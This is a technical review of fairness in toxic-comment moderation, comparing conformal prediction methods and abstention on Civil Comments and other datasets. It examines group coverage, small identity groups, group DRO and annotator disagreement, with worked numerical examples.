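Suppose software estimates that a comment has a 70% chance of mentioning Muslims and a 30% chance of mentioning no one. If the adjustment for toxic comments is 0.80 when they mention Muslims and 0.50 when they mention no one, the threshold for "toxic" is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71. The threshold for "non-toxic" uses the adjustments for harmless comments.

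Bairaktari and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration sample, the coverage of every group g satisfies

|coverage in g − (1 − α)| ≤ (1/π_g) × [C√(G/n) + G/n + max(α, 1 − α)√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)]

Here π_g is the group's share of all comments, G is the number of groups, and C is a constant that the proof does not specify. The limit on the error is looser for rarer groups, and halving that limit takes about four times as many calibration comments. Bairaktari and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate in general. Earlier analysis of Jung and others' method had implied that halving the error could take 16 times as many comments.

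The bound is far too loose to guarantee a site any particular coverage. With a calibration sample of 10,000 comments and 95% certainty, the last term alone allows an error of 53 percentage points for a group with 5% of the comments. The expected sampling error from that group's 500 comments is only about 1.3 points. The proof also assumes that the group probabilities are correct, but in practice software has to estimate them.

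Another version of the method repeats the regression for every new comment and each possible label. Its error limit shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n, so doubling the number of comments halves it. But the limit applies to coverage averaged over all the calibration samples the site might have drawn, so too much coverage in some samples can offset too little in others. This version is also much slower, which would matter on a busy platform.

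Kandinsky conformal prediction lets the groups depend on the label, so it also covers some changes that Gibbs and colleagues' method does not, such as a rise in the share of toxic comments about Muslims. The error limit is multiplied by the largest factor by which any kind of comment becomes more common. If toxic comments about Muslims become four times as common, the limit becomes four times as large.

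### The test on Civil Comments

Bairaktari and colleagues tested the method on the 16 overlapping groups in *WILDS*, which combine eight identities with the two labels. They fine-tuned DistilBERT once on the 269,038 training comments, then divided the other 178,962 between calibration and testing in 100 random ways. The target was 90% coverage, and all methods used the randomised APS score. The comparison included

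- split conformal prediction, with one threshold for all comments
- class-conditional conformal prediction, with one threshold for each label
- the conservative method, which takes the highest of the groups' thresholds
- Kandinsky conformal prediction, with group probabilities estimated by software trained on the calibration sample.

The error measure was how far each group's coverage was from 90%, in either direction, averaged over the 16 groups. With an average of 250 calibration comments per group, class-conditional sets came closest to the target. With more than 500, Kandinsky did best. It kept improving as the sample grew, while the class-conditional method did not. With 4,000 per group, Kandinsky's coverage was the closest to 90% for most groups, and its prediction sets were moderate in size.

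The reversal makes sense. The class-conditional method estimates only two thresholds, so it needs little data, but even with more data it cannot correct differences in coverage between toxic comments about Muslims and toxic comments about women. Kandinsky can correct them, but it has to estimate 16 adjustments and the group probabilities from the same sample.

The averages conceal large differences in group size. If the groups have the same proportions as in the *WILDS* test set, an average of 250 per group takes about 7,400 calibration comments in total, and an average of 4,000 takes about 119,000. Individual groups would then have roughly the following numbers:

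| Group | Average of 250 | Average of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, female | 790 | 12,600 |
| Non-toxic, Muslim | 300 | 4,800 |
| Toxic, female | 130 | 2,000 |
| Toxic, Muslim | 90 | 1,400 |
| Toxic, other religions | 30 | 460 |

Bairaktari and colleagues report that coverage was most accurate for groups with more than 2,000 calibration comments. By this estimate, all eight non-toxic groups exceed that number, but none of the toxic groups clearly does. The method therefore probably works better at keeping "non-toxic" in the sets for harmless comments than at keeping "toxic" in the sets for abusive ones.

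Averaging over groups can also hide a large error in one group. If coverage is off by one point in 15 groups and by 17 points in a sixteenth, the average error is only two points. The measure also counts errors in both directions, so a group with 95% coverage scores the same as one with 85%. The conservative method is designed to exceed the target, so this measure penalises it even when no group falls short.

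The random divisions probably made the task easier than it would be on a real site. *WILDS* keeps all comments on the same article together, but Bairaktari and colleagues mixed its validation and test comments before dividing them. Comments on one article could then be in both the calibration sample and the test set, whereas a real site has to handle new articles. All 100 runs also used the same classifier, so they don't show how much coverage would vary if developers retrained it or built it differently.

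This version of Kandinsky estimated the group probabilities using no information about each comment except the classifier's output. Two comments with the same toxicity score therefore had the same threshold for each label, even if one mentioned Muslims and the other football. The method can still correct a group's average coverage, because scores are distributed differently in different groups, but it cannot undo the effect of the word "Muslim" on an individual comment's score.

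Bairaktari and colleagues also predicted incomes in up to 31 US states, with 4,000 calibration cases per state. Kandinsky again had the most accurate coverage, and its average error stayed stable as they added states. But prediction sets grew with the number of groups in the version that uses only the model's output and the label. The sets stayed moderate and stable in size when the method could use all the information about each person. A site that wants to protect many groups may therefore get more useful sets if the method can use the text of the comments.

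### How many comments does each group need?

With a separate threshold for a group and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage from one calibration sample to another is about √(0.9 × 0.1/n_g):

| Calibration comments in the group | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 points |
| 83 | 3.3 points |
| 460 | 1.4 points |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points |
| 12,600 | 0.3 points |

If a site had only 83 calibration comments that mention Jewish people, as many as in Surana's test set, coverage for the group could easily be anywhere from 83% to 97%. Separate thresholds guarantee coverage between 90% and 91.2%, but only on average over all possible samples. In *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi studies coverage given the one calibration sample a site has. He shows that split conformal prediction comes close to its target with high probability, but with only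 83 comments, coverage could still miss the target by several percentage points.

Checking the result takes more data. If the site tests the group's coverage on another 83 comments, sampling error from both the calibration and test sets gives the measured coverage a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so a measured coverage of 82% would be weak evidence of a problem. With fewer than nine calibration comments, the method cannot set a threshold for a 90% target and has to return both labels for every comment in the group.

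A group needs 900 calibration comments to bring the standard deviation down to one point. In the *WILDS* test set, 3.6% of comments mention Black people, so a random sample would need about 25,000 comments to include 900 of them. Only 1.1% are toxic and mention Black people, so getting 900 of those would take about 78,000. A sample from an ordinary comment section would probably have to be even larger, because Borkan and colleagues partly selected these comments for their identity mentions. A site can save work by searching for comments about small groups, but it must then use them only to set those groups' thresholds or correct for their overrepresentation.

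### The price of equal coverage

When a classifier is often wrong about a group, the only way to raise coverage without improving the classifier is to return both labels more often. Suppose the single most likely label is right for 75% of a group's comments, and the classifier's score gives no clue as to which labels are wrong. If a share b of the comments gets both labels, coverage is

b + (1 − b) × 0.75

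Coverage reaches 90% when b is 0.6, so the site has to answer "both" for 60% of the group's comments. If the classifier is right 92% of the time for a group, single labels already exceed the target.

Out of 1,000 comments about the first group, 600 then go to moderators. The other 400 get a single label, which is wrong for 100 of them. Coverage is 90%, but a quarter of the site's automatic decisions are wrong, the same proportion as before. Equal coverage therefore doesn't make a single label equally trustworthy for every group.

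Fewer comments need both labels if the classifier is less confident where it is more often wrong. Suppose it is right on 95% of the half of a group's comments where it is confident, and on 55% of the other half. Its accuracy is still 75%, but the site can reach 90% coverage by giving both labels to two thirds of the uncertain half. That is 33% of all the group's comments, compared with 60% if the site chose them at random. The better uncertainty estimate thus nearly halves the extra work without any gain in accuracy.

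Surana's results suggest that equal coverage could require giving both labels to many of the comments about some groups. With standard training, the classifier mislabelled about 24% of the comments that mention white people and about 4% of background comments. If its scores were unrelated to its errors, 90% coverage in each group would require both labels for 58% of the comments that mention white people and for none of the background comments. The true figure for comments that mention white people is probably lower, since toxicity scores contain some information about errors.

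Whether this trade is fair depends on what happens to comments with both labels. If a moderator reads them within minutes, the group gains protection from wrong removals. If they stay hidden in a long queue, users who write about that group wait more often than others. Larger sets may also be less helpful to moderators.

### Correcting only the group with the worst coverage

Zhou and Sesia try to reduce the price by protecting only groups that need it. Their method, adaptively fair conformal prediction, first looks for the attribute with the worst coverage problem. For a comment section, the attributes could be whether a comment mentions Muslims, whether it mentions women, and so on. It handles each new comment as follows:

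1. Assume one of the labels for the new comment and add the comment to the calibration sample.
2. Leave out each comment in turn, build its prediction set from the others, and record whether the set misses the correct label.
3. For each attribute, find the group with the highest miss rate. If the highest of these rates is significantly above 10%, select that attribute.
4. Repeat these steps for the other label.
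5. Build an ordinary prediction set. For each attribute selected, also build a set from only those calibration comments that match the new comment on it, and combine all the labels.

The resulting sets have at least 90% coverage among comments that share the selected attribute. Zhou and Sesia illustrate the benefit with simulated medical data in which women are underrepresented and the model works badly for them. For two example patients, ordinary sets missed the correct diagnosis, while sets calibrated on every combination of race, sex and age contained too many diagnoses to be useful. The adaptive sets were small and contained the correct diagnosis.

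The selection step could be unreliable for small mention groups. The miss rate in a group of 83 comments varies by about 3.3 points through chance alone, so the highest of several rates may well belong to a small group with no real problem. Because the method only adds labels to the ordinary set, selecting a group by mistake doesn't break the guarantee, but it does send more comments to moderators. It also means the method cannot shrink sets that are needlessly large for an easy group. The basic version selects at most one attribute for each comment, though Zhou and Sesia describe extensions for several attributes and for coverage by label.

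### Limiting the gap instead

A site may care more about the gap in coverage between groups than about reaching exactly 90% in each. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap, c. Its algorithm tries the ordinary threshold and higher ones, estimating each group's coverage from the calibration sample with a margin of 1/(n_g + 1) for error. It picks the lowest threshold at which the largest gap is no more than c.

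Suppose prediction sets contain "toxic" for 95% of toxic comments about women and 80% of those about Muslims, and the site accepts a gap of up to five points. Raising the single threshold used for all comments might bring coverage to 98% and 93%, and the site wouldn't need to know which group a new comment mentions. But the sets would become larger even for groups that already had enough coverage. Using a separate threshold for each label reduces this increase in size.

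The framework supports several definitions of fairness, but not all suit toxic comment classification. Equal opportunity compares how often the prediction sets for each group's toxic comments include the label "toxic", which is coverage by group and label. Demographic parity compares how often "toxic" appears in each group's sets, whether or not the comments are toxic. In *WILDS*, comments that mention Black people are toxic far more often than those that mention Christians, so demographic parity would mean adding "toxic" to the sets for many harmless comments about Christians.

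Vadlamani and colleagues tested the framework on census, credit and social network data, but not on toxic comments. In one test, they predicted which of four income brackets people belonged to and compared nine racial groups. They used the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, under which the lowest group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. With APS, the ratio rose from 0.40 to 0.80, while the average set grew from 2.2 to 2.7 labels. With only two labels, sets can grow less before most of them contain both and become uninformative.

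Small groups limited this method as well. On data from Pokec, a Slovak social network, Vadlamani and colleagues combined region and gender into four groups and predicted one of four labels. The calibration sample of about 2,200 people included at most a few hundred for each combination of group and label, and the coverage gap was slightly above the chosen limit of ten percentage points. For a group of 83, the margin of 1/(n_g + 1) is 1.2 points, well below the 3.3 points by which the group's coverage typically varies.

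Researchers can also use the framework to audit prediction sets that someone else produces. They need a labelled sample from the same source as the calibration data, but not access to the classifier. A regulator, for example, could check whether a platform's prediction sets leave out the correct label more often for some groups.

### The need for identity data

All these methods need to know which groups the calibration comments belong to. They differ in whether they need the same information about new comments:

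| Method | Can groups overlap? | Can groups depend on the label? | Needs to know whom a new comment mentions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | No | Yes | Yes, unless groups depend only on the label |
| Most cautious threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quantile regression | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kandinsky | Yes | Yes | No, estimated probabilities are enough |
| Adaptively selected groups | Yes | In an extension | Yes |
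| Conformal Fairness | Yes | Yes | No |

For mention groups, a site could train a second classifier to detect identities in the text. The coverage guarantee would then apply only to comments in which the detector finds an identity, not to all comments that mention it. Suppose the detector finds 80% of the comments about Muslims and misses those that refer to them indirectly. If coverage is 90% for the comments it finds and 70% for the others, coverage for the whole group is 86%. Toxicity classifiers also struggle with indirect hostility, so the comments the detector misses may be the ones for which the guarantee matters most.

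Author groups are harder to handle, because a comment about parking fees contains little information about its writer's religion. A site could ask a sample of users for their religion or ethnicity and use the answers only for calibration, as Kandinsky and Conformal Fairness allow. But some users may refuse to answer, and they may write differently from those who agree.

*Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (2024) presents a method that doesn't need predefined groups. It learns from the calibration data which features go with different levels of uncertainty, and uses them to improve coverage for different kinds of cases. In a comment section, it might learn that sarcastic comments or those with a rare slang word need a higher threshold. This could help a demographic group whose comments share such a feature, even if no one specifies the group. But the learned groups may not match any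 demographic group, so the site would still need identity labels on a test sample to check whether coverage for comments about Muslims had improved.

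## Does withholding uncertain decisions help every group?

Sending uncertain comments to moderators usually makes a site's automatic decisions more accurate on average. But accuracy can improve much less for the groups on which the classifier makes mistakes most often, and it can fall for some groups.

Abstention needs no information about groups, because the same confidence cutoff applies to every comment. It helps a group only if the classifier is less confident in its wrong decisions about that group's comments than in its correct ones.

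### Confidence, margin and the accuracy curve

Jones and colleagues, whose study most later work on this problem cites, measure confidence on a logarithmic scale:

confidence = ½ × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose. Confidence is 0 when p is 0.5 and has no upper limit. Ranking comments by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the larger of the score and one minus the score, so both measures withhold the same comments for a given decided share. The logarithm only spreads out values of p near 1, which makes graphs easier to read.

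The margin equals the classifier's confidence if its prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. The Muslim mother's comment, with a score of 0.62, has a confidence of 0.24, so its margin is +0.24 if annotators called it toxic and −0.24 if they didn't. A harmless comment with a score of 0.92 has a margin of −1.22 because the classifier is confident but wrong.

With a cutoff of τ, the classifier decides correctly if the margin is at least τ and wrongly if it is −τ or lower. It withholds everything in between. Its accuracy on the comments it decides is therefore

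accuracy(τ) = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

The denominator is the decided share. Researchers can draw the accuracy curve for all comments or for one group by raising τ step by step and plotting accuracy against the decided share.

### Five datasets, three patterns

Jones and colleagues drew these curves for five datasets in which models are known to rely on misleading shortcuts. In photos of celebrities, for example, blond hair goes with being a woman, so a model that predicts hair colour tends to fail on blond men. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models decided less. The group with the lowest initial accuracy did not always benefit:

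| Dataset | Task | Accuracy of the worst group as the model decides less |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or land bird | Rises in places, falls in others |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Rises in places, falls in others |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | Rises in places, falls in others |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Rises slowly |

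On Civil Comments, the worst group tends to be toxic comments that mention Christianity, because BERT often classifies them as non-toxic. According to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the study, the worst group's accuracy never rose by more than 10 percentage points before the share of cases decided became so low that the estimates were noisy. Another confidence measure, based on running the model ten times with random parts switched off, gave similar but slightly worse results.

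Withholding uncertain decisions can widen the accuracy gaps between groups even when every group gains. On MultiNLI, as the share of examples the model decided fell from 100% to 50%, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

To judge whether a group gets its fair part of the benefit, Jones and colleagues compare each classifier with a group-agnostic reference. Suppose that a cutoff keeps 75% of all the classifier's correct decisions and 17% of its mistakes. The reference keeps 75% of the correct decisions and 17% of the mistakes in every group, picked at random. Its accuracy for group g is

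(C_g × c) / (C_g × c + I_g × i)

where C_g and I_g are the shares of the group's comments that the classifier gets right and wrong without abstention, and c and i are the fractions of correct decisions and mistakes that the cutoff keeps overall. No site could use this reference to moderate, since it requires knowing which decisions are wrong. It only shows what abstention would achieve if it worked equally well for everyone. On all five datasets, the real classifiers did substantially worse than this for the worst group.

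### Why a group that starts behind gains less

Suppose that a small group makes up 10% of comments and the classifier is right about 60% of them, compared with 95% of the others. In both groups, margins follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The small group's margins then average 0.25 and the others' 1.64. With a cutoff of 1, the classifier decides only comments that score at least 0.88 or at most 0.12:

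| | Small group | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 60% | 95% |
| Accuracy with a cutoff of 1 | 68% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy under the group-agnostic reference | 87% | 98.8% |
| Decided share with a cutoff of 1 | 33% | 74% |

Abstention helps the small group by 8 points, compared with the 27 it would gain if abstention ignored groups. Two thirds of its comments must wait for a moderator, compared with about a quarter of the others. Out of 10,000 comments, automatic mistakes fall from 850 to 142, but the small group's share of them rises from 47% to 74%.

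A higher cutoff removes both correct decisions and mistakes, and accuracy rises if it removes a larger fraction of the mistakes than of the correct decisions. In the example, raising the cutoff from 1 to 1.01 removes about 3% of the remaining mistakes on the other comments and 0.4% of the correct decisions. In the small group, it removes 1.7% of the mistakes and 1.3% of the correct decisions, so accuracy barely rises.

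Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric margin distributions, raising the cutoff never lowers accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and never raises it in a group that starts below 50%. The proof requires the distribution to be left-log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function is concave up to the mean. Normal distributions and many others meet this condition. For a group with normally distributed margins and a variance of 1, a cutoff of 1 would lower accuracy from 40% to 32%.

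This fits CelebA, where the worst group starts below 50% accuracy, but it cannot explain the curve for Civil Comments, which both rises and falls. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group starts above 50%, but its margins are asymmetric, with a long tail of confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues leave open what makes a curve change direction.

They also derive a condition that a group must meet to do as well as the group-agnostic reference at every cutoff. It applies when the classifier is right more than half the time in the worst group and more often still in the others:

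(density of the group's margins at 0) / (density of the others' margins at 0) ≥ (the group's error rate) / (the others' error rate)

The small group's error rate is eight times that of the other comments, so its comments would have to be at least eight times as likely to score close to 0.5. With the normal distributions above, they are only 3.7 times as likely.

If the two groups' margin distributions are log-concave and identical except that one is shifted to the left, the worse group can't do better than the reference at any cutoff. In simulations with normal distributions of different means and variances, the worse group fell short of the reference in most cases and beat it in some, mainly when its margins varied less than the other group's.

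### Comments that mention white people

Surana tested abstention on more identities. With standard training, withholding the 30% of the 20,000 test comments on which the classifier was least confident lowered the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. Moderators would receive 6,000 comments, including about 965 that the classifier would have got wrong, and the classifier would make 105 mistakes on the other 14,000.

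The last four columns of the table show how many percentage points each group's error rate is above that of background comments:

| Decided share | Overall error rate | White | Muslim | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The gap practically disappears for comments that mention women or men, but remains above 11 points for those that mention white people.

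Surana also writes that at least 14% of the remaining decisions for this group are wrong at every decided share, which doesn't match the last row of the table. The error rate for background comments can hardly be higher than the overall 0.75%, so the rate for comments that mention white people must be about 12%.

The two figures may come from different ways of withholding comments. The 14% refers to a graph that plots each group separately, so the comments kept are probably the 70% of those mentioning white people that the classifier is most confident about. The table seems to be based on one cutoff for all comments, which would withhold more of the comments mentioning a group if the classifier is unsure about them, and so leave fewer mistakes among the rest.

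The column for Muslims supports this reading. The error rate is at most 2.1% when 80% of comments are decided and at least 3.7% when 70% are. Withholding more comments cannot create new mistakes, so the number of decided comments about Muslims must have fallen by more than 40%. If Surana had ranked each group's comments separately, it would have fallen by only an eighth. If the table is right, a site that withholds slightly more comments overall could suddenly send a large part of all comments about Muslims to moderators. This could happen if the word "Muslim" raises the score of many harmless comments from 0.02 to 0.05.

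The difference between 12% and 14% is small compared with the sampling error. If the classifier decided half of the 276 comments that mention white people, an error rate of 12% would mean about 17 mistakes, with a standard error of almost three percentage points. But chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between these rates and the background rate.

Surana attributes the remaining mistakes to harmless comments that the classifier confidently calls toxic, such as one scored 0.91 that merely describes a man's skin as white. But the table suggests that the remaining mistakes are of a different kind. Among the comments that the classifier decides at a share of 80% but withholds at 70%, it is wrong about 5% of the time. Its scores are well calibrated overall, so its confidence in those comments must be about 0.95, and the cutoff at 70% must be at least that high. The five harmless comments that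 Surana lists have scores between 0.65 and 0.91, so all of them would go to a moderator.

The model with standard training gave a score above 0.9 to only 0.5% of the harmless comments that mention white people, which is probably a single comment. The remaining confident mistakes are therefore mostly toxic comments with scores near zero. For this group, abstention seems to protect harmless comments fairly well but let abuse through.

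The other two training methods produce more confident mistakes on harmless comments:

| Harmless comments with a score above 0.9 | Standard | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention white people | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Mention Muslims | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Mention gay or lesbian people | 0.0% | 6.4% | 3.2% |

With the reweighted classifier, a site that removes every comment scoring above 0.9 without a moderator's review would wrongly remove about one in ten harmless comments that mention white people. Abstention still lowered this classifier's overall error rate, but less steeply than with standard training.

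### Does group DRO repair abstention or break it?

Since abstention tends to widen existing accuracy gaps between groups, Jones and colleagues first tried to close those gaps by training new models with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). These models had similar accuracy in every group before abstention. As the models abstained more, the worst group's accuracy rose steadily, at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference.

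Two of the four Civil Comments groups improved only slowly. Jones and colleagues suspect that unreliable labels were the cause, because the curves looked normal once they removed comments that 50% to 60% of annotators had called toxic. A site can't filter out such comments, since it doesn't know which new comments annotators would disagree about.

Surana found the opposite. With group DRO, the overall error rate rose as the classifier decided less, so its most confident decisions were wrong more often than the rest. Both experiments used Civil Comments, but little else was the same:

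| | Jones and colleagues | Surana |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Toxic or not, with or without a mention of Christianity | First identity mentioned, combined with the label |
| Training comments | 269,038 | 160,000 |
| Smallest groups | 2,446 comments | A few hundred at most |
| Model | BERT | DistilBERT |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005, falling to zero |
| Choice of final model | Best accuracy in the worst group on validation data | Not reported |

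The figure for Surana's smallest groups is an estimate based on the test set, which has fewer than 50 toxic comments about Muslims. The training set is eight times as large, so it should have fewer than about 400 such comments. Group DRO's weights depend on each group's loss, which is erratic if the group rarely appears in a batch of 16 comments. Surana also suggests that more comments from small groups would make the weights more stable.

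The clearest difference is that Surana's group DRO didn't close the gaps in error rate. Before abstention, the error rate for comments that mention white people was 20.5 points above the background's with group DRO, compared with 19.9 points with standard training. With group DRO, the gap was 14.7 points for comments that mention Black people and 13.7 for those that mention gay or lesbian people. Jones and colleagues expect abstention to work well for all groups only if the model is about equally accurate for them to begin with, so Surana's experiment doesn't test their claim.

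That explains why some groups didn't benefit, but not why the overall error rate rose. Surana blames poor calibration, citing the overall ECE of 0.134. But a high ECE alone cannot cause this rise because, as Jones and colleagues note, the accuracy curve depends only on how the classifier ranks comments by confidence. Temperature scaling, for example, changes the ECE but not the ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also treats ranking errors as a separate reason why abstention works less well than it could, alongside others such as noisy labels and a model that is too simple.

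A shift of all scores in one direction does change the ranking. Suppose that training multiplies every comment's odds of being toxic by nine, and measure confidence on the simpler scale from 0.5 to 1:

| Comment | Score before | Confidence before | Score after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously harmless | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Harmless, mentions an identity | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
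| Toxic | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Before the shift, the classifier labels all three comments correctly and would first withhold the one that mentions an identity. After the shift, it wrongly labels that comment toxic and first withholds the obviously harmless one. If this happens often, the error rate among the decided comments rises.

Group DRO could well cause such a shift. When groups depend on the label, the method can give toxic comments much more weight than their 8% share, so the classifier overestimates how likely comments are to be toxic. Surana found higher average scores for harmless comments with group DRO. But Jones and colleagues' groups also depended on the label, so their scores may have shifted too, and abstention still worked. They didn't report calibration, so we can't compare the two models on it.

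Surana's classifier could probably still support abstention with a different measure of confidence. With group DRO, a random toxic comment outscored a random harmless one 93% of the time, almost as often as with standard training (94%). The scores therefore separate the two kinds of comments well, but 0.5 may no longer be the point where the classifier is least sure. A site could use validation comments to find that point and withhold decisions on the comments that score closest to it, though Surana did not test this.

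### Calibration within each group

Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, offer another remedy. Sufficiency means that once we know the features a classifier extracts from a comment, the comment's group tells us nothing more about its label:

P(toxic | features, group a) = P(toxic | features, group b)

Comments that the classifier can't distinguish must be equally likely to be toxic, whether or not they mention Christians. When this holds, a single correction can calibrate the scores in every group.

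Bu and colleagues prove that if scores are calibrated in every group, a higher cutoff never lowers any group's accuracy or precision (the share of comments called toxic that really are toxic). This makes sense because a calibrated classifier's least confident decisions are also its least accurate.

The proof doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across groups. If the classifier's confidence is 0.99 for most comments about one group and 0.91 for most comments about another, then with a cutoff of 0.9 it decides nearly all of them, with an error rate of 1% for the first group and 9% for the second.

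It also doesn't cover groups defined by the label, like those of Jones and colleagues, because scores cannot be calibrated within a group where every comment is toxic. Suppose 1,000 comments mention Christians. The classifier scores 800 of them 0.02, 150 of them 0.2 and 50 of them 0.9, and all three scores are perfectly calibrated, so 16, 30 and 45 of the comments are toxic. If the site raises the confidence cutoff, it gets these results:

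| Lowest confidence for a decision | Decided share | Accuracy on all decided comments | Toxic comments caught, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 94.9% | 45 of 91 (49%) |
| 0.85 | 85% | 97.5% | 45 of 61 (74%) |
| 0.95 | 80% | 98.0% | 0 of 16 (0%) |

Accuracy for the mention group rises each time, as the proof requires. Accuracy for its toxic comments first rises and then falls sharply, because the only toxic comments the classifier still decides on are those it labels harmless. A curve on Civil Comments can therefore rise and fall even with perfect calibration. A site that wants to know whether abstention lets abuse through has to check the toxic comments separately.

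To train a classifier with sufficient features, Bu and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. For each group, train a small separate classifier on the shared features, using only that group's comments.
2. For each comment, compare how likely its correct label is according to its own group's classifier and according to the classifier of a randomly drawn group.
3. Adjust the shared features to make this difference smaller, while keeping the main classifier accurate.

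If all the separate classifiers give the same answers, knowing the group adds no information. The method needs group labels during training but not for new comments.

On Civil Comments, Bu and colleagues compared comments that mention Christianity with those that don't. They used features from BERT and a small neural network on top. The area under the accuracy curve is the average accuracy over all decided shares, and the precision gap is likewise an average:

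| Training | Area under the accuracy curve | Precision gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.888 | 0.026 |
| Group DRO | 0.944 | 0.013 |
| Sufficiency | 0.943 | 0.010 |

Sufficiency did about as well as group DRO and left a slightly smaller gap. But the standard classifier was a weak baseline, because about 89% of the comments with identity labels are non-toxic and a program that called every comment non-toxic would do just as well. Bu and colleagues also report no margin of error, and the difference between 0.013 and 0.010 could easily be due to chance.

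The method made a larger difference on other datasets. On census data that Bu and colleagues had altered to create a strong bias, it reduced the precision gap between men and women from 0.220 to 0.021, but it also lowered the area under the accuracy curve from 0.931 to 0.887. On chest X-rays, group DRO widened the gap from 0.064 to 0.080, while sufficiency narrowed it to 0.031.

The evidence on group DRO is conflicting. In this study, it improved abstention on Civil Comments, as Jones and colleagues had found. But both teams compared only comments that mention Christianity with those that don't, and both groups are large. No one seems to have tested whether group DRO fails with many small groups when the model and training settings stay the same.

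### Evidence from other tasks

Debiasing can damage uncertainty estimates without much effect on accuracy. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) tested seven debiasing methods on telling happy from sad tweets in Standard American English and African American English, and on predicting people's professions from short biographies.

On the biographies, two of the methods lowered accuracy by only 0.9% and 1.5% in relative terms. But they raised the total error over all decided shares by more than 25% and 34%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the decline in performance.

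The result depended on the test data. Kuzmin and colleagues first used test sets with the same link between group and label as the training data. When they removed that link from the test sets, debiasing improved both accuracy and abstention on the tweets, and several methods did no harm on the biographies. A debiased classifier may look worse than it is if the test data contain the bias it no longer uses. Surana's test comments came from the same sample as the training comments, so both reweighting and group DRO may have looked worse than they are for this reason.

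Reweighting gave the best balance between fairness and abstention in both tasks. On the biographies, one version left abstention as effective as before. Surana's reweighted classifier didn't do as well, but it also gave some comments very large weights. The tweet results are the closest evidence here on author groups, although how well a model recognises sadness in a dialect is a poor guide to how well it recognises toxicity.

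Withholding decisions also changed which debiasing methods were fairest. Kuzmin and colleagues simulated review by people with perfect judgement by replacing the least certain predictions with the correct answers. One method was about as fair as the others when the model decided every case, but it was much less fair than both the other methods and the model without debiasing once the simulated reviewers handled 15% of the biographies.

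In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) tested abstention on five tabular datasets, with tasks such as predicting income. Errors fell as the models abstained more, but the gap between groups in positive prediction rates rose or fell unpredictably. On the income data, abstaining on 17% of cases using the best uncertainty estimate lowered the error rate from 22% to 18%, while the gap changed little (from 0.18 to 0.19).

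This is only indirect evidence about moderation, since even a perfect toxicity classifier would flag comments about some groups more often than others. A more relevant measure is the gap between groups in the share of actual positives the model finds. That gap fell from 0.17 to 0.15 with abstention, a change well within the margin of error, and it also fell to 0.15 when Rosenblatt and Witter withheld predictions at random.

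*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) did find large differences in errors, also on income data. When a model withheld its uncertain predictions, false negative rates differed by up to 0.4 between groups, with the largest difference between white men and Black women. A rule that also withheld predictions with a high risk of unfairness reduced the largest difference to 0.2. Abstention can thus help narrow gaps if the rule considers fairness as well as confidence.

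*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstention based on confidence disadvantages very small groups, and that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups. Its method falls back on evidence about the larger groups that a small group belongs to, and abstains only if the data rule out every consistent decision. For comments about Black Muslim women, the classifier would rely on evidence from comments that mention Muslim women or Black women, instead of leaving most decisions to a moderator.

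No study appears to have exactly replicated Jones and colleagues' curves for Civil Comments. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites their finding to argue against treating abstention as neutral, but does not repeat the experiment. Surana's study comes closest, but neither study tested a language model that follows a written policy.

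## Whose judgement counts as the correct label?

Calibration, coverage and accuracy all compare a classifier's output with a label, and for toxic comments that label is usually the majority vote of a few annotators. When annotators disagree, a prediction set can be right according to some of them and wrong according to others.

### Six votes to four

If six of ten annotators call the Muslim mother's comment about the idiotic article toxic, the dataset records "toxic". The prediction set {toxic} then counts as a success because it contains the recorded label, but it matches only 60% of the annotators' judgements.

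Annotators may split along group lines. If all five white annotators called the comment toxic and only one of the five non-white annotators did, the prediction set {toxic} matches 100% of the first group's judgements and 20% of the second's. Coverage of the majority label doesn't show this difference.

Coverage of the majority label can also hide a difference between mention groups. Suppose every prediction set contains one label, which matches the majority label for 90% of the comments in each of two groups, whether or not the annotators agreed. Annotators split six to four on 10% of the comments about Group A and 50% of those about Group B, and are unanimous about the rest. The set matches 90% of the judgements on unanimous comments, but only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% on split comments. Coverage of individual judgements is therefore 87% for Group A but 74% for Group B.

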